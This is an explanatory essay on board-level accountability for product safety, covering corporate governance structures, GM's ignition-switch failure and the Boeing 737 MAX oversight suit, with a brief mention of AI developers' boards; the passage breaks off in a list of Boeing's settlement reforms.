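# Board-level accountability for product and safety decisions in large firms and at AI developers

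## Who decides what in a large firm

Board-level accountability is the part of corporate governance that deals with who at the top of a company must answer for its decisions, and to whom. The Cadbury Committee, which wrote the first British code on the subject in 1992, defined corporate governance as "the system by which companies are directed and controlled". The introduction to the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024) still uses that definition.

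Board accountability is an issue because the people who own a large company usually do not run it. *Expected and Best Practice in Respect of the Standards of Governance* (Dawson and Steward, 2024) traces the problem to the limited-liability company, which could raise money by selling shares to investors who took no part in the daily work. Managers might then put their own interests ahead of the investors'. Dawson and Steward, who are governance specialists, wrote the report for the public inquiry into the British Post Office, which had prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. They consider the key question for any organisation to be who is accountable for what, and to whom.

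### From owners to managers

Shareholders sit at the top of the chain, and they decide surprisingly little. They elect the directors, and they vote on a few large matters such as a merger. They do not manage. Under the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, the business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", and every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to a corporate-law text on Open Casebook, a library of free law-school textbooks. Shareholders who dislike what the board is doing can complain to the chair, vote against its proposals, vote directors out or sell their shares. (A government that owns the whole company cannot easily sell.)

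The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the strategy and the annual accounts, sets executive pay and decides how much risk the company will take. Some policies must stay at board level, and Dawson and Steward include health and safety and whistleblowing among them. Boards keep a list of "reserved matters", which are decisions that only the board may take. A single director cannot order anything. In Delaware, the board acts by majority vote at a meeting with enough members present, or by the written consent of every member. This is one reason it is hard to attribute a board decision to any one person.

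Everything else falls to the chief executive, who proposes the strategy, runs the business and designs the organisation below. Dawson and Steward expect the chief executive to build a structure in which all employees know who they are accountable to, and to bring the board bad news as well as good. Most chief executives also gather their direct subordinates into an executive committee. Despite its name, this is a management meeting, and it is not independent of the chief executive, who chairs it.

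A board committee is a small group of directors to which the full board delegates part of its work. The audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, the remuneration committee sets senior pay, and the nominations committee looks for new directors. Financial firms must usually have a risk committee too, while in other companies the audit committee often oversees risk. In Delaware, a committee can consist of one director and exercise nearly all the board's powers, but it cannot change the company's bylaws or approve matters that must by statute be submitted to shareholders.

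The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, advises in its *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2025) that the whole board should remain fully responsible for decisions even when it delegates work to a committee, unless the law provides otherwise. Dawson and Steward also warn of gaps between committees. Product safety could easily fall into one, since none of the usual committees has it in its title.

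### One board or two

British and American companies have a single board. In Britain the chief executive sits on it as a voting member, often with the finance chief, but most of the members are non-executive directors, who take no part in daily operations. Many of these are independent, meaning that they have no material tie to the firm's management. An executive director such as the finance chief shares the board's duty to supervise the chief executive, but also takes instructions from the chief executive in daily work.

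British boards work under a governance code as well as company law. A listed company may depart from the code's detailed provisions if it explains why ("comply or explain"). The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) added a provision that, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, boards must declare whether their material internal controls work or explain why they make no such declaration. Each board decides which controls are material, so a board that does not consider product testing a material control need not report on it.

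Germany splits the work between two boards. The management board runs the company day to day, while the supervisory board appoints and dismisses the managers, sets their pay, advises on strategy and approves major decisions (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026, *The Governance System of Germany*). Nobody may sit on both. Daimler Truck, a large German manufacturer, describes its management board as managing the enterprise independently. This is a fair summary of the law, because the supervisory board can withhold its consent from certain kinds of transaction but cannot take over the management.

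In Germany, employees fill a third of the supervisory board seats in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones. The chair, usually a shareholder representative, breaks ties, so shareholders normally prevail. These rules lead to large boards. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger put the average supervisory board among companies in Germany's main share index at 15 members, compared with 10.7 for large American companies and 10 for British ones.

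Neither design is clearly better at catching a dangerous product. The German supervisory board is more independent of management because no executive sits on it, but this also means it relies on what managers choose to report and whatever its employee members hear at work. The OECD notes that non-executive directors everywhere have less access to information than the managers they oversee, and it recommends giving them direct contact with people like the internal auditor and the chief risk officer.

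### Responsibility, accountability and consequences

People use "responsible" and "accountable" as if they were the same word, and a good deal of confusion follows. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or make a decision, and a manager can delegate it. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence, and it stays with the person who delegates. A factory manager who asks a deputy to run the safety checks has passed on the responsibility for them. If the deputy skips the checks, the factory manager must still answer to head office. (Dawson and Steward define accountability more loosely, and include informal expectations and a voluntary choice to answer for one's actions. The narrower sense is more useful for working out who answered for a particular decision.)

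Full accountability requires an executive both to explain a decision and to face consequences for it, but one can happen without the other. A parliamentary committee can question a chief executive for three hours on live television, but it has no power to dismiss anyone. The board does have that power and can use it in an afternoon, though it may also pay a generous settlement and give no public account of what went wrong.

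The law sometimes deliberately shields directors from personal liability for a company's decisions. Delaware directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A company may also write into its charter that directors will owe no damages for careless decisions, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's official guide to its corporate law. The reasoning is that investors want directors to take sensible risks, and directors would not take them if they feared ruin after every bad result. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so directors can still be liable for breaching Delaware's duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to have a reporting system and to act on its warnings.

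German law is harsher on managers, at least on paper. A member of the management board who breaches the duty of care must compensate the company, even if the supervisory board approved the decision. In a dispute, the manager must prove that he or she took proper care.

### A delegation schedule at work

No board could approve every purchase and design change in a company with a hundred thousand employees, so boards approve a delegation-of-authority schedule, which lists who may decide what. Dawson and Steward write that these schemes name people or positions and state the scale of what each may approve, "usually in financial terms".

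An invented example shows how spending-based approval limits work and where they go wrong. Suppose a company makes domestic gas boilers. Under its schedule, an engineer may approve a design change costing up to $50,000, a vice-president may approve one costing up to $5 million, and the board decides on anything above that. An engineer proposes replacing a valve with a cheaper one. Retooling will cost $30,000, so the engineer is allowed to approve the change alone and does so.

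By then, several other people have contributed to the decision to use the new valve. The test laboratory passed the valve at normal operating temperatures, and the purchasing department picked the supplier. The vice-president approved a cost-reduction programme in which the valve was one of four hundred items, and the board approved the annual plan that contained the programme. Two winters later, some of the valves leak and people die.

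Each of these people can truthfully describe their own part, but no one decided to accept the risk of a gas leak. The engineer had authority over a $30,000 expense. The laboratory answered the engineer's question, which did not cover a boiler running hot for a week in January. The board never heard about the valve. The company lacked a decision owner for the safety question, meaning an identifiable person who had the authority to decide it and would answer for the decision.

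The schedule sorts decisions by how much they cost the company, which is a poor guide to how much harm they can do. A company can fix this by also sorting some decisions by kind. The boiler maker could require a named safety engineer to sign off on any change to a part that holds back gas, whatever the change costs, and require managers to tell the board about any such change made against that engineer's advice. But every extra signature slows the work, and a board that asks to see every safety question will soon be skimming hundreds of pages a month. More signatures could also make things worse, since each signatory may assume that another one did the checking.

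### Who has no seat

The families who bought the boilers had no part in these decisions. They held no shares, so they had no vote, and nobody represented them on the board. The same is true of people who live near a chemical plant or fly on an aircraft.

Most governance codes ask directors to consider the people their decisions affect. The OECD expects boards to take account of, and deal fairly with, the interests of workers, creditors, customers, suppliers and affected communities. The *German Corporate Governance Code* goes somewhat further and treats the interests of the workforce and other affected groups as part of the enterprise's own best interests. But a duty to consider someone's interests is much weaker than a duty to answer to them, because a customer who thinks a board gave too little weight to safety cannot remove any of its directors.

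One could give outsiders board seats, much as Germany does for employees. The OECD advises against treating a board as an assembly of constituency representatives, and it holds that even employee directors owe the company the same duties as other directors. The sensible worry is that directors who each speak for a faction may bargain with one another instead of judging what is best for the company.

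Shareholders' financial interest in a company does not necessarily lead them to protect its customers. The usual argument against giving customers a board seat is that a company that harms them will lose money, so its shareholders will see to their safety. Dawson and Steward list a version of this among the assumptions behind the British codes: if the finances are sound, the other things on which the business depends will get strong oversight too. They note that none of these assumptions necessarily holds, and that short-term gains may come at the expense of long-term performance. The cheap valve, for example, improved the accounts for two years. Outsiders therefore have to rely on regulators and courts and, after a disaster, on an inquiry.

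### Inquiries after a failure

A corporate failure inquiry investigates how a company came to collapse or do serious harm. Much of what the public knows about decisions inside large firms comes from these inquiries, so it matters what evidence each kind can obtain.

A statutory inquiry has the strongest powers. In Britain a minister sets one up, usually under the Inquiries Act 2005, and its chair can order witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence, although lawyers' confidential advice stays protected. The Post Office inquiry is one example. The chair may criticise people by name but cannot rule that anyone is guilty of a crime or liable for damages, so any legal penalty requires a separate case.

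Companies also commission their own inquiries, typically by hiring a law firm that reports to the board. The investigators can often move quickly because the company opens its files to them and can instruct its staff to cooperate. They cannot compel former employees, suppliers or regulators to do so. The board also sets the questions and often decides how much to publish, which is a problem when its own conduct is at issue.

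Parliamentary inquiries get their power mainly from publicity. A US congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and a witness who defies it risks prosecution for contempt. A House of Commons committee can also summon witnesses and papers, but has few practical ways to punish those who refuse. Members question each witness for a few minutes at a time, often along party lines, and rarely have the staff to work through a large company's records.

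All of these inquiries look backwards, which limits what they can fairly conclude. Investigators already know which valve leaked, so a laboratory note about high temperatures looks to them like a plain warning. At the time, it may have been one of several thousand notes, most of them about problems that came to nothing. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Inquiries also do not normally study companies that made decisions in the same way and had no accident, so it is hard to tell whether a practice they condemn caused the failure or is simply how most firms work.

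Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess directors who had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith, even if their decision turned out badly. The State of Delaware explains that courts look instead at how the directors decided, including how long they had the information, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. An inquiry can ask managers the same questions, but it will get reliable answers only if someone recorded, before the outcome was known, what the decision was and who was making it. Otherwise it has to rely on the memories of people who know the outcome and may have a lot to lose.

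## How a decision loses its owner inside management: the General Motors ignition switch

A case much like the boiler valve happened at General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker. In February 2014, GM began recalling small cars whose ignition key could slip out of position on the road, about twelve years after one of its engineers had approved the switch. The board and the new chief executive, Mary Barra, hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) traced the problem through a series of committees and often could not establish who had made a decision.

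### Twelve years with a weak switch

An ignition switch needs enough turning resistance, or torque, to hold the key in the "Run" position. GM specified 20 newton-centimetres, with a minimum of 15. In February 2002 an engineer at Delphi, the supplier, told GM that the torque was as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The engineer warned that fixing this could crack parts of the switch and disrupt its electrical functions. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the switch, replied that Delphi should do nothing if more torque would destroy it. He called it "the switch from hell" and let it go into production.

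When the key slipped into "Accessory", the engine stalled and the power steering, power brakes and airbags stopped working. Valukas told the Senate in written evidence that GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production but did not consider them a safety issue (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The engineers who investigated the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags were disabled in Accessory. Valukas told a House hearing in June 2014 that GM staff continued to treat the switch as a matter of customer convenience until about 2009 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

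Once GM had classed the problem as an inconvenience, it made sense to ask whether a fix was worth the money. Two committees that reviewed changes to cars in production took up the question. In February 2005 GM sent dealers, but not customers, a notice about the stalls, which suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. A presentation to one of the committees the next month listed two "Best Solutions", and Valukas found that neither involved improving the switch. At an April 2014 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member read out GM's reasons: tooling and parts cost too much, and no solution was "an acceptable business case".

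Members of Congress put the cost of the fix at 57 cents, according to the Associated Press' *Congress Demands Answers From GM's CEO On Defect* (2014). GM also turned down a change to the key head that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. GM's rules required a new number for any change to a part's fit, form or function, and he later conceded to Valukas that the stronger switch was such a change. Keeping the old number misled GM's investigators for years. Cars from the 2008 model year onwards had a very different accident record from earlier cars, but the part number indicated that the switch was the same. Valukas told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that colleagues went back to DeGiorgio four times to ask whether anything had changed, and that he said no.

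GM staff noticed in 2007 that airbags in Cobalts were failing to deploy. People outside the company linked the failures to the ignition switch that same year, but GM's own investigation lacked urgency. One investigator received the assignment without a deadline and put it in the queue with his other work. The breakthrough came in 2013, when an expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, a young woman killed in a Cobalt, took apart two switches from different years and found a difference between them. GM took another ten months to recall the cars. Its outside expert did not confirm the difference until October, and the recall committee met in December without ordering a recall. Nobody had told the committee straight away about the deaths, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

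### The count of the dead and the penalties

GM recalled about 2.6 million cars. In 2014 it linked 13 deaths to the switch, and by September 2015 it had acknowledged 15. However, the compensation fund it set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted 124 death claims and 275 injury claims, out of 4,343 claims in total, and paid out $594.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015).

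The fund used a generous test. Autoblog (2015) reported that its lawyers made no technical evaluations and ignored any negligence by the driver, and that 61 percent of the accepted claims may have involved another factor, such as an unworn seat belt. So 124 is the number of deaths the fund accepted as linked to the switch, and some of those people might have died anyway. But the count also leaves out any deaths for which families did not apply.

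GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five more. None was a top executive, though they included a vice-president for regulatory affairs and a senior product-liability lawyer (Guarino, 2014, *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch*). GM paid the road-safety regulator $35 million, then the maximum penalty for failing to report the defect.

The criminal case cost GM far more: $900 million under a September 2015 agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to the regulator and had misled consumers, and it accepted an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors suspended the charges for three years and agreed to seek their dismissal if GM kept to the terms. Bloomberg (2015) reported that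 prosecutors charged no individuals.

### Agreement without action

Barra described to Valukas what people at the company called the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", in which a person crosses their arms and points outwards at others to indicate that the job is someone else's.

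The underlying tendency, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, is for people to feel less obliged to act when others who could act are present. Committees are prone to it because each member can assume that someone better informed has checked a potential problem. One of the two committees that considered the switch included specialists from across the car's systems so that someone would notice if a fault in one affected another. It should have caught the airbag problem, but although it had the right specialists, none of them was assigned to look for it.

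The committees also left investigators little evidence. Valukas told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that when he tried to establish who had closed the 2005 investigation of the Cobalt, he found no notes, and everyone who had been at the meeting said someone else was responsible. He wrote of "an astonishing number of committees" and found the actual decision-maker impossible to identify, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), an article by NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors.

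Information got lost between departments in a similar way. GM had at least some of the information from two outside reports on Cobalt crashes in its own files, but the people investigating the airbags did not know this and eventually got the information from third parties. After members of Congress sent Barra follow-up questions, Godown (2014), GM's head of government relations, wrote in a covering letter that several people had contributed to the answers because "no single person at GM was involved in all of the events".

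Staff were also careful about what they wrote down. Valukas told the House committee that people at GM were sensitive about the word "stalls", and that this may have taught employees to avoid words that would force hard questions. The dealer notice of February 2005 did mention a possible stall, however. Representative Gene Green suggested that the notes were missing because lawyers can subpoena them. One employee told the investigators that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed GM had forced his predecessor out for doing so.

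The lawyers were in a good position to see the pattern, since the families' lawsuits came to them. In 2011 GM's outside counsel warned that juries might award punitive damages because the company had left the problem alone for so long. In-house lawyers failed to heed such warnings, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. They asked for another investigation, but when it stalled they kept settling claims. Valukas testified that Michael Millikin, the general counsel, was among the senior people who did not know about the defect for years. Valukas also searched the legal department's emails for signs that lawyers had settled cases to hide the defect, and found none. But a lawyer who settles one crash at a time does not need to ask what is wrong with the car, so the settlements may have had much the same effect.

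### Approval by cost and approval by severity

DeGiorgio could approve a switch far below specification on his own because nothing in GM's process stopped him. Approval levels based on spending would not have helped, because an engineer can sign off on a part this cheap, and accepting the weak version added nothing to the budget. Improving the switch cost money, so a proposal to do so needed committee approval and a business case. Rules like these require more authority to fix a dangerous part than to leave it alone. Fitting a better part to all 2.6 million cars as they were built would have cost about $1.5 million, or 57 cents each.

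A trigger based on severity of harm depends on what happens if the part fails. Suppose GM had required a named safety executive to approve any part that missed its specification or failed on the road, if its failure could cut the engine, steering, brakes or airbags of a moving car. The 9.5 reading would have gone to that executive in 2002. Losing power steering at speed is dangerous enough to require approval, even though nobody understood the effect on the airbags. In 2005 the same executive would have had to sign the decision to close the investigation, and so would have owned it. Someone other than DeGiorgio would also have known about the redesign in 2006.

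The rule should list physical events, such as the engine cutting out on the road. If it covered "safety issues", GM's engineers would have left the switch out, because they honestly thought of a stall as an annoyance. Ordinary employees could see the danger of a stall. In October 2005 a GM employee's Chevrolet Impala, a different model, stalled at 45 miles an hour after hitting a pothole. She emailed colleagues that this was a serious safety problem and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled the Impala in June 2014.

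DeGiorgio told nobody that the switch was below specification, according to Fortune's (2014) summary of Valukas's findings. A severity trigger cannot work if the only person who knows the test result keeps it to himself. GM would have needed the supplier to send failed results to a second person as well.

The executive could also be swamped with too many cases. Cars stall for many reasons, including an empty tank, and plenty of parts miss a specification harmlessly. Representative Marsha Blackburn pointed out at the hearing that even the stronger 2006 switch tested below the required torque, yet reports of airbags failing to deploy fell dramatically. This is a reason to sort deviations by the harm they could do to people, so that senior staff see the few that could kill.

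Valukas's recommendations go some way towards this. He proposed high-level review before GM used any out-of-specification part, and sign-off by named individuals before anyone closed a reported problem without action. He also wanted GM to reaffirm that the lack of a business case was no reason to close a safety issue. Barra accepted all of these under oath. She had already moved safety decisions to the top of the company and created a vice-president for global vehicle safety. It was less certain that employees would then speak up. Representative Diana DeGette said a source close to GM had told her the dismissals had only made people more afraid for their jobs.

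### What the senior leaders knew

Valukas concluded that GM's most senior people, including Barra and earlier chief executives, did not know about the defective switch until the very end. Barra testified that she heard of a problem with the Cobalt in December 2013 and learned on 31 January 2014 that it involved the ignition switch.

Critics had several reasons for doubt. Jenner & Block was one of GM's regular law firms, and GM was its client for the investigation. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Valukas in a letter that his report was "a corporate defense against criminal charges". Its first complaint was that the report omitted documents showing that top management regarded stalling as a safety defect (Center for Auto Safety, 2014). The group also objected, in its separate *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, that he had interviewed nobody about the choice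 in 2001 between this switch and a safer design. DeGette pointed out that an executive who worked on the airbag problem in 2012 had reported directly to Barra for part of that time. Barra replied that he never told her about it.

Valukas answered that his team had tested what people said against the documents rather than taking anyone's word. They held about 350 interviews with more than 230 witnesses and copied the hard drives of top executives. He acknowledged that Delphi did not let him interview its staff and that the main lawyers for the victims did not answer his letters. He left it to government officials and the courts to judge whether witnesses were credible.

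Prosecutors partly supported Valukas's account. They praised GM's internal investigation as "swift and robust", and they traced knowledge of the defect up to "certain supervisors and attorneys", without mentioning the chief executive or the board. But Valukas had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld what they considered safety information, while the U.S. Attorney's Office said that GM knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and that staff then took active steps to keep the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process. The company hid the defect from its regulator for about 20 months.

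Valukas may also have placed too much blame on DeGiorgio. His team found nobody else at GM who knew that the switch was below specification. But *A Fatally Flawed Switch, and a Burdened GM Engineer* (2014), an article based partly on an interview with DeGiorgio, quotes an early email in which he told GM co-workers that the test failure was "significant". They therefore knew there had been a problem, though they may have assumed it was fixed, because he also wrote that Delphi had promised modified switches.

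The public evidence supports the finding that GM's top leaders did not know about the switch, but their ignorance is a weak defence. DeGette called it alarming and said it did not absolve them. They had delegated the engineering but were still accountable for an organisation in which a fatal defect could go unreported to them for years. The board's legal obligations were much weaker, and a Delaware court dismissed a shareholder suit against GM's directors over the switch.

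## What must reach the board: Boeing and the duty of oversight

Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to make an honest effort to find out about dangerous parts, though not to know about every one. It applies to the directors of every Delaware corporation, including those of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The suit against GM's directors failed because the shareholders could not show bad faith. A similar suit against Boeing's directors got further. It followed the crashes of two of the company's 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

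### How the duty developed

Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a healthcare company whose shareholders sued its directors over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, approved a settlement of that suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has an adequate reporting system. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Judges have repeated the remark so often that one, Morgan Zurn, placed it "among the hoariest of Chancery clichés", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*.

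The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in 2006 in *Stone v. Ritter*, a suit against the directors of a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won, but the court set the test that judges still use. Shareholders must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it, which usually means they ignored a serious warning, or "red flag".

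In both situations the shareholders must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court in *Stone* treated this as disloyalty, so a charter that excuses directors from paying damages for carelessness does not protect them.

Until about 2019, judges dismissed almost all of these suits at an early stage, according to *Boeing*, a memorandum by Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues from the law firm Fried Frank. That year the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Its board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety, and no requirement that managers keep it informed. Managers gave the board some favourable information but withheld much less favourable reports.

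The court let the suit go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. They could design the monitoring system however they liked, and it did not have to succeed, but they could not let managers decide what the board heard about the risk most likely to kill customers.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled that officers also owe the duty of oversight. The case concerned McDonald's former head of human resources and sexual harassment at the company. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area. A head of product safety, for example, must gather information about product safety and report serious problems upwards.

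### Who gets to sue

A Caremark claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. The board normally decides whether a company sues anyone, which creates a conflict of interest when the potential defendants are the directors. Shareholders can bring a "derivative" suit on the company's behalf, but they must first ask the board to act or explain why asking would be futile. To show futility, they must usually state specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

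The judge decides this before any trial, drawing reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. If the suit survives, the shareholders win only the right to continue, which lets them demand more documents and question witnesses under oath. Many defendants would rather settle at this point.

The same rule makes it hard for shareholders to sue officers. In the 737 MAX case, shareholders also brought a claim against Boeing's officers, but the judge dismissed it because the shareholders did not explain why the board could not judge the claim fairly. The McDonald's ruling therefore helps boards sue careless or disloyal managers more than it helps shareholders do so, and a board may not want to bring a case that would expose its own conduct.

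### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The position of its engines tended to tilt the nose upwards in flight, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single external sensor, and lightning, freezing temperatures or a bird could make that sensor give false readings. In both crashes the software forced the aircraft down.

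According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary of the shareholders' complaint, Boeing rejected as too expensive a feature that would have detected false readings. The company also secured a lighter training requirement for pilots, and the training materials left out MCAS. Boeing's own safety studies indicated that MCAS could cause a catastrophe if a pilot took more than a few seconds to react. In September 2020, after investigating the aircraft, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator. The committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that had certified the plane.

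The House investigators concentrated on engineers, managers and the FAA. The fullest public account of the directors comes from the shareholders' suit, led by two public pension funds. Zurn (2021) drew the facts in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* from the funds' complaint and the company documents attached to it, and those facts were never tested at trial.

Boeing's board had five committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The Audit Committee, which handled risk in general, received a yearly report on compliance risks and regular updates from the chief ethics and compliance officer, so the board did have some reporting system. But Zurn found on the record before her that the committee never mentioned the word "safety" from the start of the MAX's development until regulators grounded it. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, had observed that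 the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Several airlines, including Southwest, Delta and Alaska, had board-level safety committees at the time.

The full board did no better, since it had no regular slot for safety on its agenda and no rule requiring managers to report on it. When the directors approved the MAX, they were mainly concerned with how quickly and cheaply Boeing could build a competitor to the Airbus. They then let the chief executive decide the final specifications without requiring him to come back to the board. The programme was large enough to need the directors' consent, but nobody asked them to consider the safety of the design as a separate question.

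Boeing's internal process for employees to report safety concerns had no link to the board, so the engineers' worries about the aircraft did not reach the directors. The company also had a recent history of safety problems. The FAA had grounded another Boeing model, the 787, in 2013 after battery fires, and in 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a group of safety and quality cases with the regulator.

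### Between the two crashes

The first MAX crash happened in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The world's press covered it, so the directors almost certainly knew about it, but the documents contained no sign that they asked management for information. Management first wrote to them about the crash a week later, on 5 November, saying that the aircraft was safe and suggesting that the flight crew was at fault.

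On 12 November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the MAX had serious engineering defects and that Boeing had concealed them from regulators and pilots. The board held an optional call on 23 November and kept no minutes. At the regular December meeting, directors discussed how to restore profitability and efficiency. The Audit Committee discussed the crash during parts of five-minute slots on supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues.

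In February 2019, the board decided to put off an internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following month. In April, after the FAA had grounded the fleet, the directors set aside time to discuss aircraft safety and heard for the first time from the heads of engineering and safety at Boeing's airliner division.

Zurn concluded that the shareholders had made out both kinds of claim. They had plausibly alleged that the board had no reporting system for safety before the first crash, and that in the months after it the directors ignored a red flag, treating the crash as a public relations problem and a litigation risk. The second claim seems more damning. Before October 2018, a board might honestly have believed that engineers and the FAA were keeping the aircraft safe, but this was much harder to believe after a new plane had crashed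 into the sea and a newspaper had explained why.

The shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were falling short. Zurn could have inferred this from the long list of failures, as the Supreme Court had done in *Marchand*. She found more direct evidence in directors' emails after the second crash, which discussed the need for safety reports to the board, and in public claims about safety monitoring that the board had not carried out. One director had described procedures he knew from another company, including yearly presentations on product safety. Weinstein and colleagues note that the court cited his suggestion as evidence of bad faith because it indicated that some directors knew what they should have been doing.

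This is a little hard on a director who was trying to fix the problem. If a sensible proposal can become evidence against the whole board, a cautious company lawyer might advise directors not to put such proposals in writing.

Boeing's directors disputed the ruling. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, they pointed out that Zurn had only a "partial record" and said they were confident about what the full one would contain. The parties settled in November 2021, so she never saw it. The crashes, the role of the software and Boeing's failure to explain it properly are well established. The claim that the directors acted in bad faith remains an allegation that a judge found plausible.

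### Minutes as evidence

Before suing, the shareholders used section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books and records. Boeing gave them more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages. Zurn considered it reasonable to assume that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist", a passage company lawyers have quoted ever since. If the minutes of a meeting did not mention aircraft safety, she inferred that the directors had not discussed it.

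The inference is fair at an early stage because the company holds the documents and has good reason to produce any that help its directors. It applies only until both sides can call witnesses, so a director could still testify at trial that a conversation took place. But few of these cases reach trial, so the outcome often depends on the minutes.

At GM, the lack of notes protected whoever had closed the 2005 investigation of the Cobalt. But under Zurn's approach a gap in the board's records counts against the directors, so boards have a strong reason to write down what they considered. The law firm Weil Gotshal told its clients on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that if an agenda gives a subject five minutes, a court will assume the board spent five minutes on it.

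A good record does not guarantee that the board discussed the issue well. Lawyers usually draft or review board minutes, and they now know which words a judge will look for. A sentence saying that directors "discussed product safety and asked questions" could describe an hour of hard argument or a brief, polite exchange. More useful minutes would record what the directors asked, what answer they received and what they told management to do.

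Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company records in March 2025 by amending Section 220 to define which books and records they can request. The list includes board and committee minutes and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions, but generally not emails. Shareholders must also describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. A court can order a company to produce other documents if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

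Supporters of the change wanted to stop expensive searches through executives' inboxes before anyone had filed a suit. The expense is real, as Boeing's 630,000 pages suggest. But the emails between Boeing's directors were some of the best evidence that they knew they were falling short, and shareholders in a similar case today might never see such emails. The formal records would still show the thin agendas and the lack of a safety committee. The amendments therefore seem to weaken claims that depend on what directors privately knew more than claims that a board had no reporting system.

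### Why the suit against GM's directors failed

Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the ignition-switch suit in June 2015, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision the next year. The shareholders accepted that GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, but complained that a better one would have told the directors about the defective switch and the deaths. Glasscock held that this accused the directors of doing their job badly but did not suggest that they had knowingly failed to do it.

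The shareholders could not show that the directors had ignored a warning either, because the warnings had reached only people far below the board. Valukas's finding that GM's leaders did not know about the switch therefore gave the directors a good legal defence, although it reflected poorly on the company.

Boeing's board had a general risk system too, and its Audit Committee received yearly reports. The cases differ partly because the first crash gave Boeing's directors a warning that nobody could keep from them, and partly because of *Marchand*, which the Supreme Court decided four years after Glasscock's ruling. Glasscock could treat a general system for reporting risk as enough, but Zurn had to consider whether the board had tried to monitor the particular risk on which the business depended.

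It is hard to say how the GM suit would end today. A judge would probably call vehicle safety mission critical for a carmaker, but the shareholders would probably lose again if the minutes showed that the board discussed it regularly, even superficially.

### The settlement and the door plug

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, one of the largest sums ever in a derivative suit, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), an article on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The court approved the settlement in March 2022.

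The settlement also committed Boeing to a set of reforms:

- an independent Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, which the directors had already set up in 2019
- a product safety organisation reporting to both the chief engineer and that committee
- regular safety reports to the board
- at least three directors with experience of aerospace, engineering or product safety
- different people as chief executive and chair

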